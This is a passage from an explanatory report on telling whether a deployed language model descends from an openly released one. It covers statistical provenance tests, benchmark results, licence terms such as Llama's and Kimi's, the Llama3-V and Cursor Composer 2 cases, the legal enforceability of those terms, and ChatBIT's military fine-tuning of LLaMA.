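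A one-to-one matching of units would be more convincing, because similar training recipes don't put thousands of units in the same order. *AWM* describes a matching method for heavily retrained models, including upcycled ones. Huawei could also have released training logs and early versions of the model, which would have let outsiders check whether it began from random weights.

### Distilled models and hidden weights

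Distillation copies no weights, so a competitor that distils ClaimDesk 2 into a new model would pass all of these tests without deception. Zhu and colleagues define such a model as independent if it started from its own random numbers.

The tests also require the weights, which the firm behind ClaimDesk 2 keeps private. If the firm agreed to an inspection or a court ordered one, it might not have to hand over the whole model, because an auditor could compute a modelDNA fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes on the firm's own machines. The auditor would also have to verify that the inspected model is the one customers use, since the firm could present an unrelated model and keep running a descendant of Larch.

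## Testing descent by asking the model questions

Even without ClaimDesk 2's weights, Northfield can open an account, send prompts and compare the replies with Larch's. It can start with any secret questions it planted before release, but other tests need no preparation.

Such tests work because a fine-tuned model still answers many questions the way its parent model does. But separately trained models also give similar answers, because they are trained on much of the same text. Northfield therefore has to show that ClaimDesk 2's answers match Larch's more closely than an unrelated model's would.

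### Comparing the next word

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare models one word at a time. Northfield would apply their test as follows:

1. It collects a few thousand unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". It leaves out sentences like "To be or not to", which almost every model completes in the same way.
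2. It sends each sentence to ClaimDesk 2 and to Larch, and records the token that each model considers most likely to come next. If the service picks its words partly at random, Northfield asks several times and takes the most common reply.
3. It calculates the share of sentences on which the two models agree.
4. It repeats the comparison between ClaimDesk 2 and a group of control models, which have similar abilities to Larch but can't be ancestors of ClaimDesk 2.
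5. It concludes that ClaimDesk 2 descends from Larch only if the agreement with Larch exceeds the agreement with every control by more than chance would explain.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Among the small base models that Nikolić and colleagues examined, pairs of models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64%.

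The method was tested on two sets of models from Hugging Face. One contains 10 base models with one to four billion weights and 100 fine-tuned versions of them. The other contains 57 smaller base models, 383 derivatives, and some models with no known parent. The method had to find the right parent among all the base models in the set. Precision is the share of its answers that were right, and recall is the share of derivatives whose parent it found.

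| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. When the investigator already suspected a particular parent, precision was close to 100%, because an error then had to point to that one model. However, this version of the experiment chose the wrong parents at random, while in a real dispute the accuser usually picks a suspect because it already looks similar.

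### A worked example

Suppose that over 1,000 prompts ClaimDesk 2 agrees with Larch on 30% and with the closest control on 22%. A two-proportion test divides the difference by the amount that luck in the choice of prompts would typically produce. The average of the two rates is 0.26, so

z = (0.30 − 0.22) / √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) = 0.08 / 0.0196 ≈ 4.1

If the true rates were equal, a lead this large would appear only about twice in 100,000 tries. (All the models answer the same prompts, so the two rates aren't fully independent. This probably makes the test slightly too cautious.)

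A buyer who doesn't know which model ClaimDesk 2 came from might test 100 candidate parents instead of one. At the usual threshold of 5%, about five unrelated candidates would pass by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of candidates, which gives 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. Larch's result of about 0.00002 still passes easily. A candidate with a z of 2.5, or a p-value of about 0.006, would have passed if it were the only one tested, but it fails here.

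Nikolić and colleagues use a refined version of this correction. They pick the candidate with the highest agreement and compare it with every other candidate and every control. This test can fail to identify a parent if the list contains close relatives. For example, if Northfield's own chat version of Larch agrees with ClaimDesk 2 on 29% of prompts, the top candidate's lead of one percentage point gives a z of only 0.5, and the test identifies no parent.

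The p-value accounts only for luck in the choice of prompts. It doesn't distinguish resemblance due to descent from resemblance due to similar training data. With enough prompts, the test will detect even a slight resemblance between two models trained on similar text, so precision falls as the number of prompts grows. For example, a lead of 23% to 22% gives a z of 0.5 with 1,000 prompts but 3.8 with 50,000.

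*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) reports a false match of this kind. A research group had trained two Pythia models separately on nearly the same text. The two models agreed on 80% of prompts, while one agreed with its fine-tuned descendant on only 77%. Agreement with ten models from other developers ranged from 49% to 65%. With those ten as controls, the test linked the two Pythia models with a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. The prompts came from text that both models had probably trained on, which may have raised their agreement.

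A control with the same training data would have prevented the mistake, but an investigator can rarely find one. Poor controls cause errors in ordinary cases too. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller models included some specialised for subjects such as medicine and programming.

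### Choosing more telling questions

Prompting with random sentences wastes most of the investigator's queries, because many models continue a given sentence in the same way. Nikolić and colleagues improved their prompts by generating 64 at a time and keeping the one that best separated the known models. Chosen this way, 500 prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead tailors its prompts to one base model. Its method, LLMPrint, picks two words at random, such as "maple" and "copper". The prompt is a request for a random word, followed by a string of tokens that looks like nonsense. A search program adjusts this string until the base model is slightly more likely to answer "maple" than "copper" and rarely answers with anything else.

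The preference has to be slight because many models might share a strong one. A slight preference depends on small details of the base model's training, so an unrelated model may just as easily lean towards "copper". If unrelated models behaved like coin tosses, one of them would match about 150 of 300 such preferences, give or take 9. A descendant that had kept 80% of them would match 240. Real models don't behave like coin tosses, so Hu and colleagues set the threshold by testing models they know to be unrelated. The investigator can read each preference directly if the service returns probabilities, and otherwise sends the same prompt many times and counts the replies.

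Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models, with 463 further-trained and 230 quantized suspect models. They report high detection rates and almost no false positives. Most of the descendants that the test missed had lost much of their general ability.

*DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines trigger prompts, which bring out a model's characteristic way of responding, with questions that test its knowledge in different subjects. Two models with the same parent should show similar patterns in both. Yan and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuned, quantized and safety-trained versions of four base models, released by companies and individuals. It scored above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, at separating related models from unrelated ones.

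*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for a model's characteristic mistakes. Correct answers reveal little about descent because most good models give them. An unusual wrong answer that two models share on a multiple-choice question is better evidence of a connection.

Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models. It shows each question to the base model four times, with the options in a different order each time, so that a habit of choosing "B" isn't mistaken for a preference for a particular answer. It keeps a question only if the base model usually chooses the same wrong option, prefers it by a clear margin and chooses it more often than an unrelated model does. It then ranks the remaining questions by how strongly the base model favors its answer and how rarely the unrelated model chooses it, and uses the top 40.

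In one example, the base model was Qwen2.5-7B. Its chat version gave the same answer as the base model on 32 of 40 random questions, and Qwen3-1.7B, which has a separate origin, did so on 21. On the 40 selected questions, the chat version matched the base model 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B matched it 10 times.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 88% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Preparing the questions took about four and a half minutes for each base model, and testing a suspect took 38 seconds. The method requires a product that will answer exam questions, and the firm could restrict ClaimDesk 2 to insurance questions. The questions come from a public exam, so an operator could train a model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method against an operator who did this.

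### Chat formats, system prompts and retrieval

Most products change the user's prompt before it reaches the model. A chat service, for example, adds markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. Given "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", a base model may continue with "manuscript", while a chat model may reply that the sentence seems incomplete. The first words of these outputs differ even if the two models have almost the same weights.

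Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters for the next-word comparison. Using the agreement rate without a control group, they calculated how often a related pair scored higher than an unrelated pair, which would be 50% by guessing. When all models received plain text, the comparison ranked the pairs correctly 99% of the time for base models. This fell to 46% when the base models received plain text but most of the suspects used their normal chat format. With chat models as the source, it was 72%. Northfield should therefore compare ClaimDesk 2 with a chat version of Larch and keep the formats as similar as possible.

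LLMPrint ranked only 52% of pairs correctly in the same study, far below the results its inventors report. Zhang and colleagues used fewer word pairs and a much shorter search, because they estimated that the full version would take more than 240 days on one graphics processor. The low score is therefore weak evidence against the original method, but the long running time is an obstacle to using that method on many base models.

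In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called LeaFBench to compare eight methods under realistic conditions. It contains 149 model instances made from seven base models and covers 13 kinds of modification. Some modifications change the weights, such as fine-tuning, quantization and merging. Others change only how the model runs, such as system prompts, different sampling settings and retrieval, in which the product looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

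Four of the methods need only the model's replies. LLMmap sends a few diagnostic questions and uses a trained network to compare the answers. Model Equality Testing (MET) checks statistically whether two sets of replies could come from the same model. TRAP searches for a string of tokens that makes the base model give one particular answer, then checks whether the suspect model gives it too. A simpler method compares the average meaning of the replies. The table shows how often three of these methods ranked a related pair above an unrelated one, alongside HuRef, an invariant comparison of the weights.

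| Modification | HuRef (reads weights) | LLMmap | MET | TRAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction training only | 100% | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 54% | 51% | 62% |
| Quantization | 100% | 55% | 59% | 74% |
| Merging | 99% | 58% | 57% | 67% |
| Distillation | 100% | 52% | 56% | 57% |
| General system prompt | no effect | 65% | 66% | 73% |
| Role-playing prompt | no effect | 68% | 72% | 76% |
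| Retrieval | no effect | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of LLMmap and MET almost to chance. System prompts and retrieval reduced accuracy less, but the methods' accuracy was already low. At a false positive rate of 1%, the four methods that use only a model's replies found between 23% and 36% of the related pairs, while HuRef found 94%.

These four methods have an overall accuracy between 82% and 89%, at best about three percentage points higher than a test that always answered "unrelated." Such a test would be right about 86% of the time, because roughly six in seven pairs in the benchmark are unrelated.

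The standard-deviation curves that Yoon and colleagues used to accuse Huawei performed best, with 99% detection at the same false positive rate. This result supports the statistic but adds only a little support for the accusation, because a benchmark with just seven base models offers few chances to see whether two companies could arrive at similar curves independently.

LeaFBench did not test the methods of Nikolić, Hu or Yan and their colleagues, and Stemma did not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma in a similar way, with system prompts, role-playing, step-by-step reasoning, retrieval and several sampling settings. Stemma identified 94% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. This is far enough from LeaFBench's results to suggest a real improvement, although its inventors chose the models and conditions themselves. Their retrieval test, for example, added general encyclopaedia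 passages to exam questions. Getting an exam answer from a product instructed to discuss only claims is harder.

An operator can also combine several models in one product. ClaimDesk 2 could use a descendant of Larch for letters and another company's model for everything else, or have a second model reword every answer. Shao and colleagues point out that this weakens the traces of any one model, and that a match no longer shows which part of the product it came from.

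### Telling descent from distillation

The distillation row in the table is ambiguous, because the word can mean training a new model from scratch on another model's answers or further training an existing model on them. HuRef compares weights, so it can't recognise a model trained from scratch on Larch's answers. It recognised every distilled model in LeaFBench, so these models must have started from the base model's weights and then been trained on another model's answers.

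Zhang and colleagues define the category this way. One of their distilled models is a Mistral model that someone trained on answers from a DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had built on Qwen. The correct base model is Mistral. Results for such models show whether a test still recognises the base model after this training, but not how often it would mistake the teacher model for the base model.

That mistake is a serious risk for any test that compares replies. A competitor that trains Qwen on ClaimDesk 2's replies, for example, may pick up characteristic mistakes that came from Larch. Its model's behaviour could then match Larch's closely even though its weights came from Qwen. If Larch's licence covers only copies and derivatives of the weights, Northfield would be accusing the competitor of a breach it hadn't committed.

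Northfield can reduce this risk by adding models that it knows other people trained on Larch's answers to the control group. A suspect that resembles Larch much more closely than these models do is more likely to be a real descendant. But a model trained on ten times as many of Larch's answers as the controls might also resemble Larch more closely than they do, without sharing any of its weights. An investigator would need the suspect's weights or reliable training records to settle the question.

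### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues test for descent using the order of a model's training text, which two developers can't share by accident. Developers normally shuffle the text, so chance decides whether Larch sees an article about beekeeping early or late. Models remember recent text slightly better. If ClaimDesk 2 predicts the later passages in Larch's training order better than the earlier ones, it must have some connection to that training run. A model trained on the same passages in another order would not show this pattern.

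To run the test, Northfield takes a random sample of its training passages and measures the probability ClaimDesk 2 assigns to each one. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so Northfield subtracts the score from an unrelated reference model. It then calculates the rank correlation between these adjusted scores and the passages' positions in training. The expected correlation for an unrelated model is zero, and because the training order was random, the p-value is exact whatever the passages contain.

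The correlation is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The strength of the evidence, in standard deviations, is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of passages. A correlation of 0.01 gives about 1 standard deviation with 10,000 passages, which is too weak to count as evidence, but about 10 with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers publish the training data. All but six had p-values of about 1 in 100 million or lower. The three clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also found no link between the two Pythia models that had confused the next-word comparison, with p-values of 0.15 and 0.96. Another Pythia model was apparently mislabelled, since it showed a strong trace of a different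 training set from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

If ClaimDesk 2 returns only text, Northfield can estimate the probabilities by sending the start of each passage and checking whether the model's next word matches the passage. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that getting a p-value below 0.001 this way would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for a small model. But they assume about 56 million very short requests, which the operator would probably notice or block.

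The main limitation is that the investigator has to know the training order. Northfield knows the order for Larch, but a government tracing Qwen or Llama would need the developer's help. Developers often keep their training data secret for legal or commercial reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of just one harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

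The same idea can work on text alone, without a watermark. In one version, the investigator looks for short word sequences that the text shares with each part of the training data. This took over a million tokens to produce even moderate evidence against an unmodified Pythia model. In another version, the developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data reordered, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from OLMo 2, the typical p-value was between 0.001 and 0.01, though individual results varied widely. In experiments on very small models, this version lost its power after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of data. It would probably not identify the debt collector's letter if the collector had fine-tuned Larch heavily.

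A positive result rules out coincidence but not necessarily distillation. Text generated by Larch carries a faint trace of the order of its training data, so a model trained on a great deal of that text might pick up some of the trace. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

### Screening a market and testing one suspect

Searching a whole market for derivatives can produce more false positives than true ones, as can checking thousands of letters for a watermark. Suppose a regulator wants to find all the products built on Larch and tests 10,000 models, of which 100 are true derivatives. The test finds 90% of derivatives and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 derivatives, but also 1% of the 9,900 other models, which is 99. Fewer than half of the 189 flagged models descend from Larch.

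The table repeats the calculation with the detection rates of Stemma and TRAP, and with a much lower false positive rate.

| Test | Derivatives flagged | Other models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% detection, 1% false positives | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Stemma, 88% detection, 1% false positives | 88 | 99 | 47% |
| TRAP, 23% detection, 1% false positives | 23 | 99 | 19% |
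| 90% detection, 0.01% false positives | 90 | 1 | 99% |

The false positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate, but it is harder to measure. To show with reasonable confidence that it is below 0.01%, researchers would have to test about 30,000 unrelated models without a false match. Stemma's main benchmark has 672 unrelated pairs, made from only 56 models.

For the same reason, high precision in an experiment may not carry over to the market. Most of the suspects in Nikolić and colleagues' benchmarks were derivatives, so there were few unrelated models to flag by mistake. On a set that is half derivatives, the regulator's 90% test would have 99% precision.

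A match is more convincing if there was already a reason to suspect the product. Suppose a former employee says that ClaimDesk 2 uses Larch, and Northfield thinks this is as likely to be true as false. A match is 90 times as likely from a derivative as from an unrelated model, so it raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 90 to 1, or about 99%. For a product picked at random from the 10,000, the same match raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 90 to 99, or about 48%. Northfield therefore can't screen the market, pick a match and present it as if it had already suspected that firm.

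Screening can still narrow the search. Only 10 of the 9,811 unflagged models are derivatives, so the regulator can set these models aside for now, although those 10 are likely to include deliberately disguised models. The regulator can then run the stricter training-order test on the 189 flagged models. At $180 per model, this would cost about $34,000, compared with $1.8 million for all 10,000. With a threshold of 0.001, the test should leave on average only 0.1 of the 99 false matches, provided that those matches are coincidences and not distilled models.

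A second test that also compares replies would help the regulator less than a different kind of evidence, such as access to the weights. If two models have similar training data, both tests can be wrong for the same reason, so the regulator can't simply multiply their error rates. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn against basing enforcement on a Stemma score alone, and recommend checking it against licences and development records.

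## Licence terms and the record of enforcing them

Tests of descent can identify a base model, but they rarely reveal who runs it or for what purpose. A licence can require users to disclose some of this information. If Northfield required credit and everyone complied, the chat window that insurers use would display the name Larch, and nobody would need a test to identify the base model.

### What the main licences require

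Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little. Anyone who distributes a copy must include the licence text and copyright notice, and Apache 2.0 also requires a note in any file they have changed. These duties apply only to people who distribute copies. The firm behind ClaimDesk 2 keeps the model on its own servers, so under a permissive licence it would not have to mention Larch to its customers.

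Responsible AI licences (RAIL) add a list of forbidden uses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) gives surveillance and generating misinformation as examples. Anyone who shares or hosts the model must pass these restrictions on to their own users. The RAIL licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although a developer has no technical means of doing this on someone else's machine. Users don't have to report what they do with the model, so the developer may never learn of misuse it has the right to object to.

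Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 would produce more information about downstream use. A company that offers a product containing the model must display "Built with Llama" on its website, in the interface or in the documentation. Anyone who releases a model built on Llama, or distilled by training on Llama's output, must give it a name that begins with "Llama". An acceptable-use policy bans military applications and many other uses. Companies that have more than 700 million monthly users when Meta releases a version need separate permission to use it, but a company that passes the limit later can keep using that version.

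The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition, which AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Compliance would reveal both the base model and the operator, because the name would appear on the operator's own product.

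### Kimi K3 and separate agreements

Moonshot AI kept the display rule for Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, and added a rule for companies that sell access to the model. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any twelve months, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The rule doesn't apply to companies that build the model into particular features of their own products, or to routing services that only relay requests.

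Moonshot is therefore likely to learn which large companies host K3, and those companies hold the customer accounts. In August it was negotiating revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host the model, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China's Moonshot In Talks With Microsoft, Amazon, Google Over K3 Revenue Sharing* (2026). A host that shares revenue has to report how much it earns from the model, but not necessarily who its customers are. The House Homeland Security Committee describes such deals as part of a wider Chinese strategy in which "the monetization phase has begun".

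The public may learn less from K3's licence than from K2's, because K3's display rule exempts internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or its certified hosting partners. If Airbnb ran its support systems on K3 instead of Qwen, the assistant that talks to guests would fall under the display rule, but the model that summarises support cases would be exempt as long as only staff read the summaries. Airbnb could avoid displaying the name at all by renting K3 from a certified partner.

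| Licence | Must a hosted product name its base model? | Who needs a separate agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | No | Nobody |
| RAIL | No, but it must pass on the use restrictions | Nobody |
| Llama 3.1 and 4 | Yes | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release |
| Kimi K2 | Only above 100 million users or $20 million in revenue a month | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 | As for K2, with exemptions for internal use and certified partners | Model hosts with over $20 million in revenue a year |

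Other developers have also restricted commercial use. MiniMax's licence for its M2.7 model, which BestHub quotes, allows free use for personal projects and for non-commercial research and education. BestHub links the change to Chinese cloud companies that had begun selling cheap coding subscriptions based on open models. Terms can change between versions too. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor in November. A company that upgrades has to read the new licence rather than assume that K3's terms still apply.

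None of the licences in the table requires ordinary users to tell the developer what they use the model for. Even if every user complied fully, Northfield would have to find out the purpose by other means.

### How licence terms get lost

Software projects often have licences that conflict with those of the models they use. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected licence data on 1.6 million models, traced 6,999 popular ones into 136,375 software projects, and compared each model's licence with the licences of the projects whose code loads it. Of the 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) were in conflict.

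Projects were least likely to keep a model's type of licence when that licence was written specifically for AI. Only 0.4% of links from models with such a licence led to a project with the same kind of licence, compared with 6.7% for non-commercial licences and 91.9% for permissive ones. Most developers seem to apply a permissive licence to their project without considering the model's terms.

These conflicts are mismatches between labels, and a court might not treat them as breaches. A developer can publish an application's code under the MIT licence and have the program download Llama from Hugging Face when it starts. The MIT label covers only the developer's code, while Llama remains under Meta's licence. Jewitt and colleagues count this as a conflict because AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. This pattern, an AI licence followed by a permissive one,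 accounts for 109,214 of the conflicts, and without it the rate would be 5.3%. When they used the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover AI-specific terms, the rate was 3.2%. Under the rules of an earlier study, it was 1.1%.

The 35.5% is therefore better evidence that applications' licences omit the model's restrictions than of how many developers break the law. Someone who reads only the application's licence would not learn that Meta forbids certain uses. Carelessness probably explains much of this, since developers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence.

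Developers often fail to meet even the modest duties in permissive licences. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence. The full licence text was missing from 95.8% of the repositories, and only 3.2% contained both the text and a copyright notice. When a model came with the required documents, only 5.75% of the applications that used it preserved the notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the applications included a licence text and copyright notice for their own code. Software developers know how to document a licence, but most don't do so for models. Uploaders of derivatives also leave many licence fields blank. Because these omissions are so common, a missing notice doesn't suggest that someone is hiding a model's origin.

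### Llama3-V

The dispute over Llama3-V in 2024 shows how outsiders can expose a copy when its weights are public. At the end of May, two Stanford students and a third developer released the model, which could interpret images, and said they had trained it for less than $500. Users soon noticed that its code and configuration closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University had released about a week earlier. Llama3-V's weights also ran with MiniCPM's code once the parameters were renamed.

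The most striking evidence was that Llama3-V could read characters on the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese manuscripts more than 2,000 years old, and made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model. ModelBest's team had trained its model to read the slips using images it had scanned and labelled itself and had not published. This private data unintentionally served as a mark for tracing the model.

The Llama3-V team at first said it had reused only MiniCPM's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Within about a week of the release, two of the three developers apologised publicly, said the third had written the code, and withdrew the model. Wang and colleagues cite the case as an example of developers falsely claiming to have trained a model from scratch. ModelBest is not known to have sued. Public embarrassment achieved what a licence claim would probably have sought, but these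 developers had put their names to the model and cared about their reputations.

### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Composer 2's weights were private, so nobody could compare them with Kimi's. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours by using a proxy, a program on the user's own computer that records traffic between an application and the internet. One of Cursor's requests contained the model's internal name, kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast, in which "rl" probably stands for reinforcement learning.

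Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did so again. If it had renamed the model or kept the block, Fynn would have found nothing. An internal name is also weaker evidence than a comparison of weights, but Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger said not naming Kimi at launch was a mistake.

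Some of Moonshot's own staff seem to have been surprised. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Moonshot's tokenizer team found that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's and publicly questioned Cursor about its licence and payment. A shared tokenizer doesn't prove descent, since anyone can download one and train a new model with it. Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

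It is not clear whether Cursor breached the licence. The public licence for K2.5, quoted in cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, has the same display rule as K2's. The rule's threshold concerns revenue and users, so Cursor's valuation of $29.3 billion does not show that it exceeded the threshold, though BestHub argues that it does. Better evidence is Cursor's announcement in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, which is four times the limit. Cursor's interface displayed only the name Composer 2, so Cursor broke the public licence if it applied unchanged.

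However, Moonshot can grant other terms, and its agreement with Fireworks may have removed the display requirement. Neither company has published that agreement. Moonshot's statement makes a claim against Cursor unlikely, but it doesn't mention the display requirement. Under K3's licence, a company in Cursor's position might be exempt, because the requirement doesn't apply to customers of certified partners.

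Fireworks could have identified Cursor as a Kimi user from its own accounts, without any test. Outsiders could not see those accounts. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the House committees later concluded that the Chinese base of Cursor's model became public only because an outside developer identified it.

### Lawsuits, takedown notices and revoked licences

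No developer is publicly known to have sued a downstream user for breaking the licence of openly released weights, or to have revoked such a user's licence. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, likewise found that no model developer had gone to court to enforce its terms of use, although users broke them regularly. Meta called the Chinese military researchers' use of Llama in ChatBIT unauthorised, but no lawsuit is known to have followed.

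Two well-known takedown requests concerned other kinds of dispute. In October 2022 Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a disagreement with its partner Runway, which had published the model, over who had the right to release it. Stability AI then withdrew the request. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded leaked weights of the first LLaMA model, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. GitHub took the program down, but the weights kept circulating elsewhere.

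The closest precedent for a licence claim is a 2021 lawsuit by the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, against the German company ChessBase. They sued ChessBase for selling a modified version of Stockfish, with its own neural network added, without meeting the terms of the program's open-source licence. The developers had already declared the company's licence terminated. In a 2022 settlement, ChessBase agreed to stop selling the affected products and would regain the right to distribute Stockfish after a year. The case shows that volunteers can enforce a free licence against a business, but their claim rested on human-written code, which copyright clearly protects.

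Developers may be enforcing their licences privately despite the lack of lawsuits over weights. A developer can send a letter and settle for payment or a credit, and both sides may prefer to keep this confidential. Moonshot's arrangement with Fireworks and Cursor became public only because of an oversight in Cursor's software. Many breaches must also go unnoticed, and a developer that wants its model to spread has a commercial reason not to frighten users.

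### Would a court enforce the terms?

A developer's legal position depends heavily on whether copyright protects the weights. Copyright binds everyone who copies a work, including people who never saw the licence, whereas a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. If copyright protects Larch, Northfield has a potential claim against a debt collector who got the file from a friend; otherwise it may have none.

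Henderson and Lemley think copyright mostly does not protect model weights. American law requires a human author, but a training program calculates the weights, and no person chooses their values. The cost of training does not matter, because American copyright rewards creative choices rather than expense.

Developers can reply that people choose the training data, design the model and decide how to train it. They can also point to compiled software, which copyright protects even though a compiler produces the final file. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote Larch's weights in another form first. The argument from human choices is stronger for a small model trained on a carefully selected collection than for one trained on much of the internet.

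Jewitt and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of enforcement. They treat models as software components and consider the law on distributing them fairly settled, because courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who ignored such conditions could be liable for copyright infringement. They also warn that if a repository lacks the licence text, its users may have no valid permission. But the court cases concerned code written by people, so Northfield can rely on them only if weights qualify for copyright. A developer that labels a model "MIT" and then sues someone for relying on the label would also struggle to win.

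Other laws may protect weights where copyright doesn't. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court relied on unfair competition law to rule for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister company, against a camera app operator that had copied the structure and parameters of Douyin's model for turning photographs into comics. Douyin had never released that model, however, and a company that invites everyone to copy its weights would find it harder to argue that the copying is unfair.

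A contract claim avoids the copyright question but requires showing that the user agreed to the terms. Someone who clicks "accept" on a Hugging Face access form has probably formed a contract, but someone who downloads an ungated file may never have seen the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an American court refused to bind users who had downloaded a program without noticing its licence. If Northfield gates Larch, it could probably hold our engineer to the terms, but not the colleague who received the disk from her.

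American courts also reject some contract claims that duplicate copyright protection. Henderson and Lemley expect this to weaken model licences further. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), however, the court allowed a contract claim over an open-source licence to proceed despite that objection, although it had not yet decided whether the defendant was liable.

Suing a foreign company is harder still. Meta's licence requires disputes to be heard in California courts, but a Chinese company with no assets in the United States could ignore a judgment unless Meta persuaded a Chinese court to enforce it. The Kimi K3 licence names neither a court nor a governing law, so the parties might first have to argue about where to hold the case. Moonshot would find it easier to pursue an American company such as Cursor, whose offices and revenue are within reach of American courts.

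Even a developer that wins may struggle to prove how much it lost. Northfield gives Larch away, so a user who omits the credit hasn't avoided a fee. Northfield could argue that it lost publicity, but that would be hard to price. A court order to add the credit or stop using the model might be worth more than damages. Moonshot would have a stronger claim against a large host that sold K3 without an agreement, because the fees other hosts pay would indicate what that host should have paid.

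## Military, surveillance and criminal uses that came to light

Meta's licence bans military use of Llama, but Meta receives no notice when an army downloads the model. The known cases came to light when researchers published papers, military units advertised for suppliers, the makers of a surveillance tool also used a service whose provider was monitoring accounts, and a hacker left his files on an open server. Each kind of evidence reveals different facts about the base model, the operator and the purpose.

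### ChatBIT and other published research

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) described it in a Chinese defence journal. Three of the paper's six authors work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

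They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 dialogue records they collected online. They wanted its answers to questions about open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material) to contain fewer made-up facts.

They compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had also built on a Llama model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so an answer with one wrong date can still score well. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue should use more of the expected vocabulary whether or not it is more accurate.

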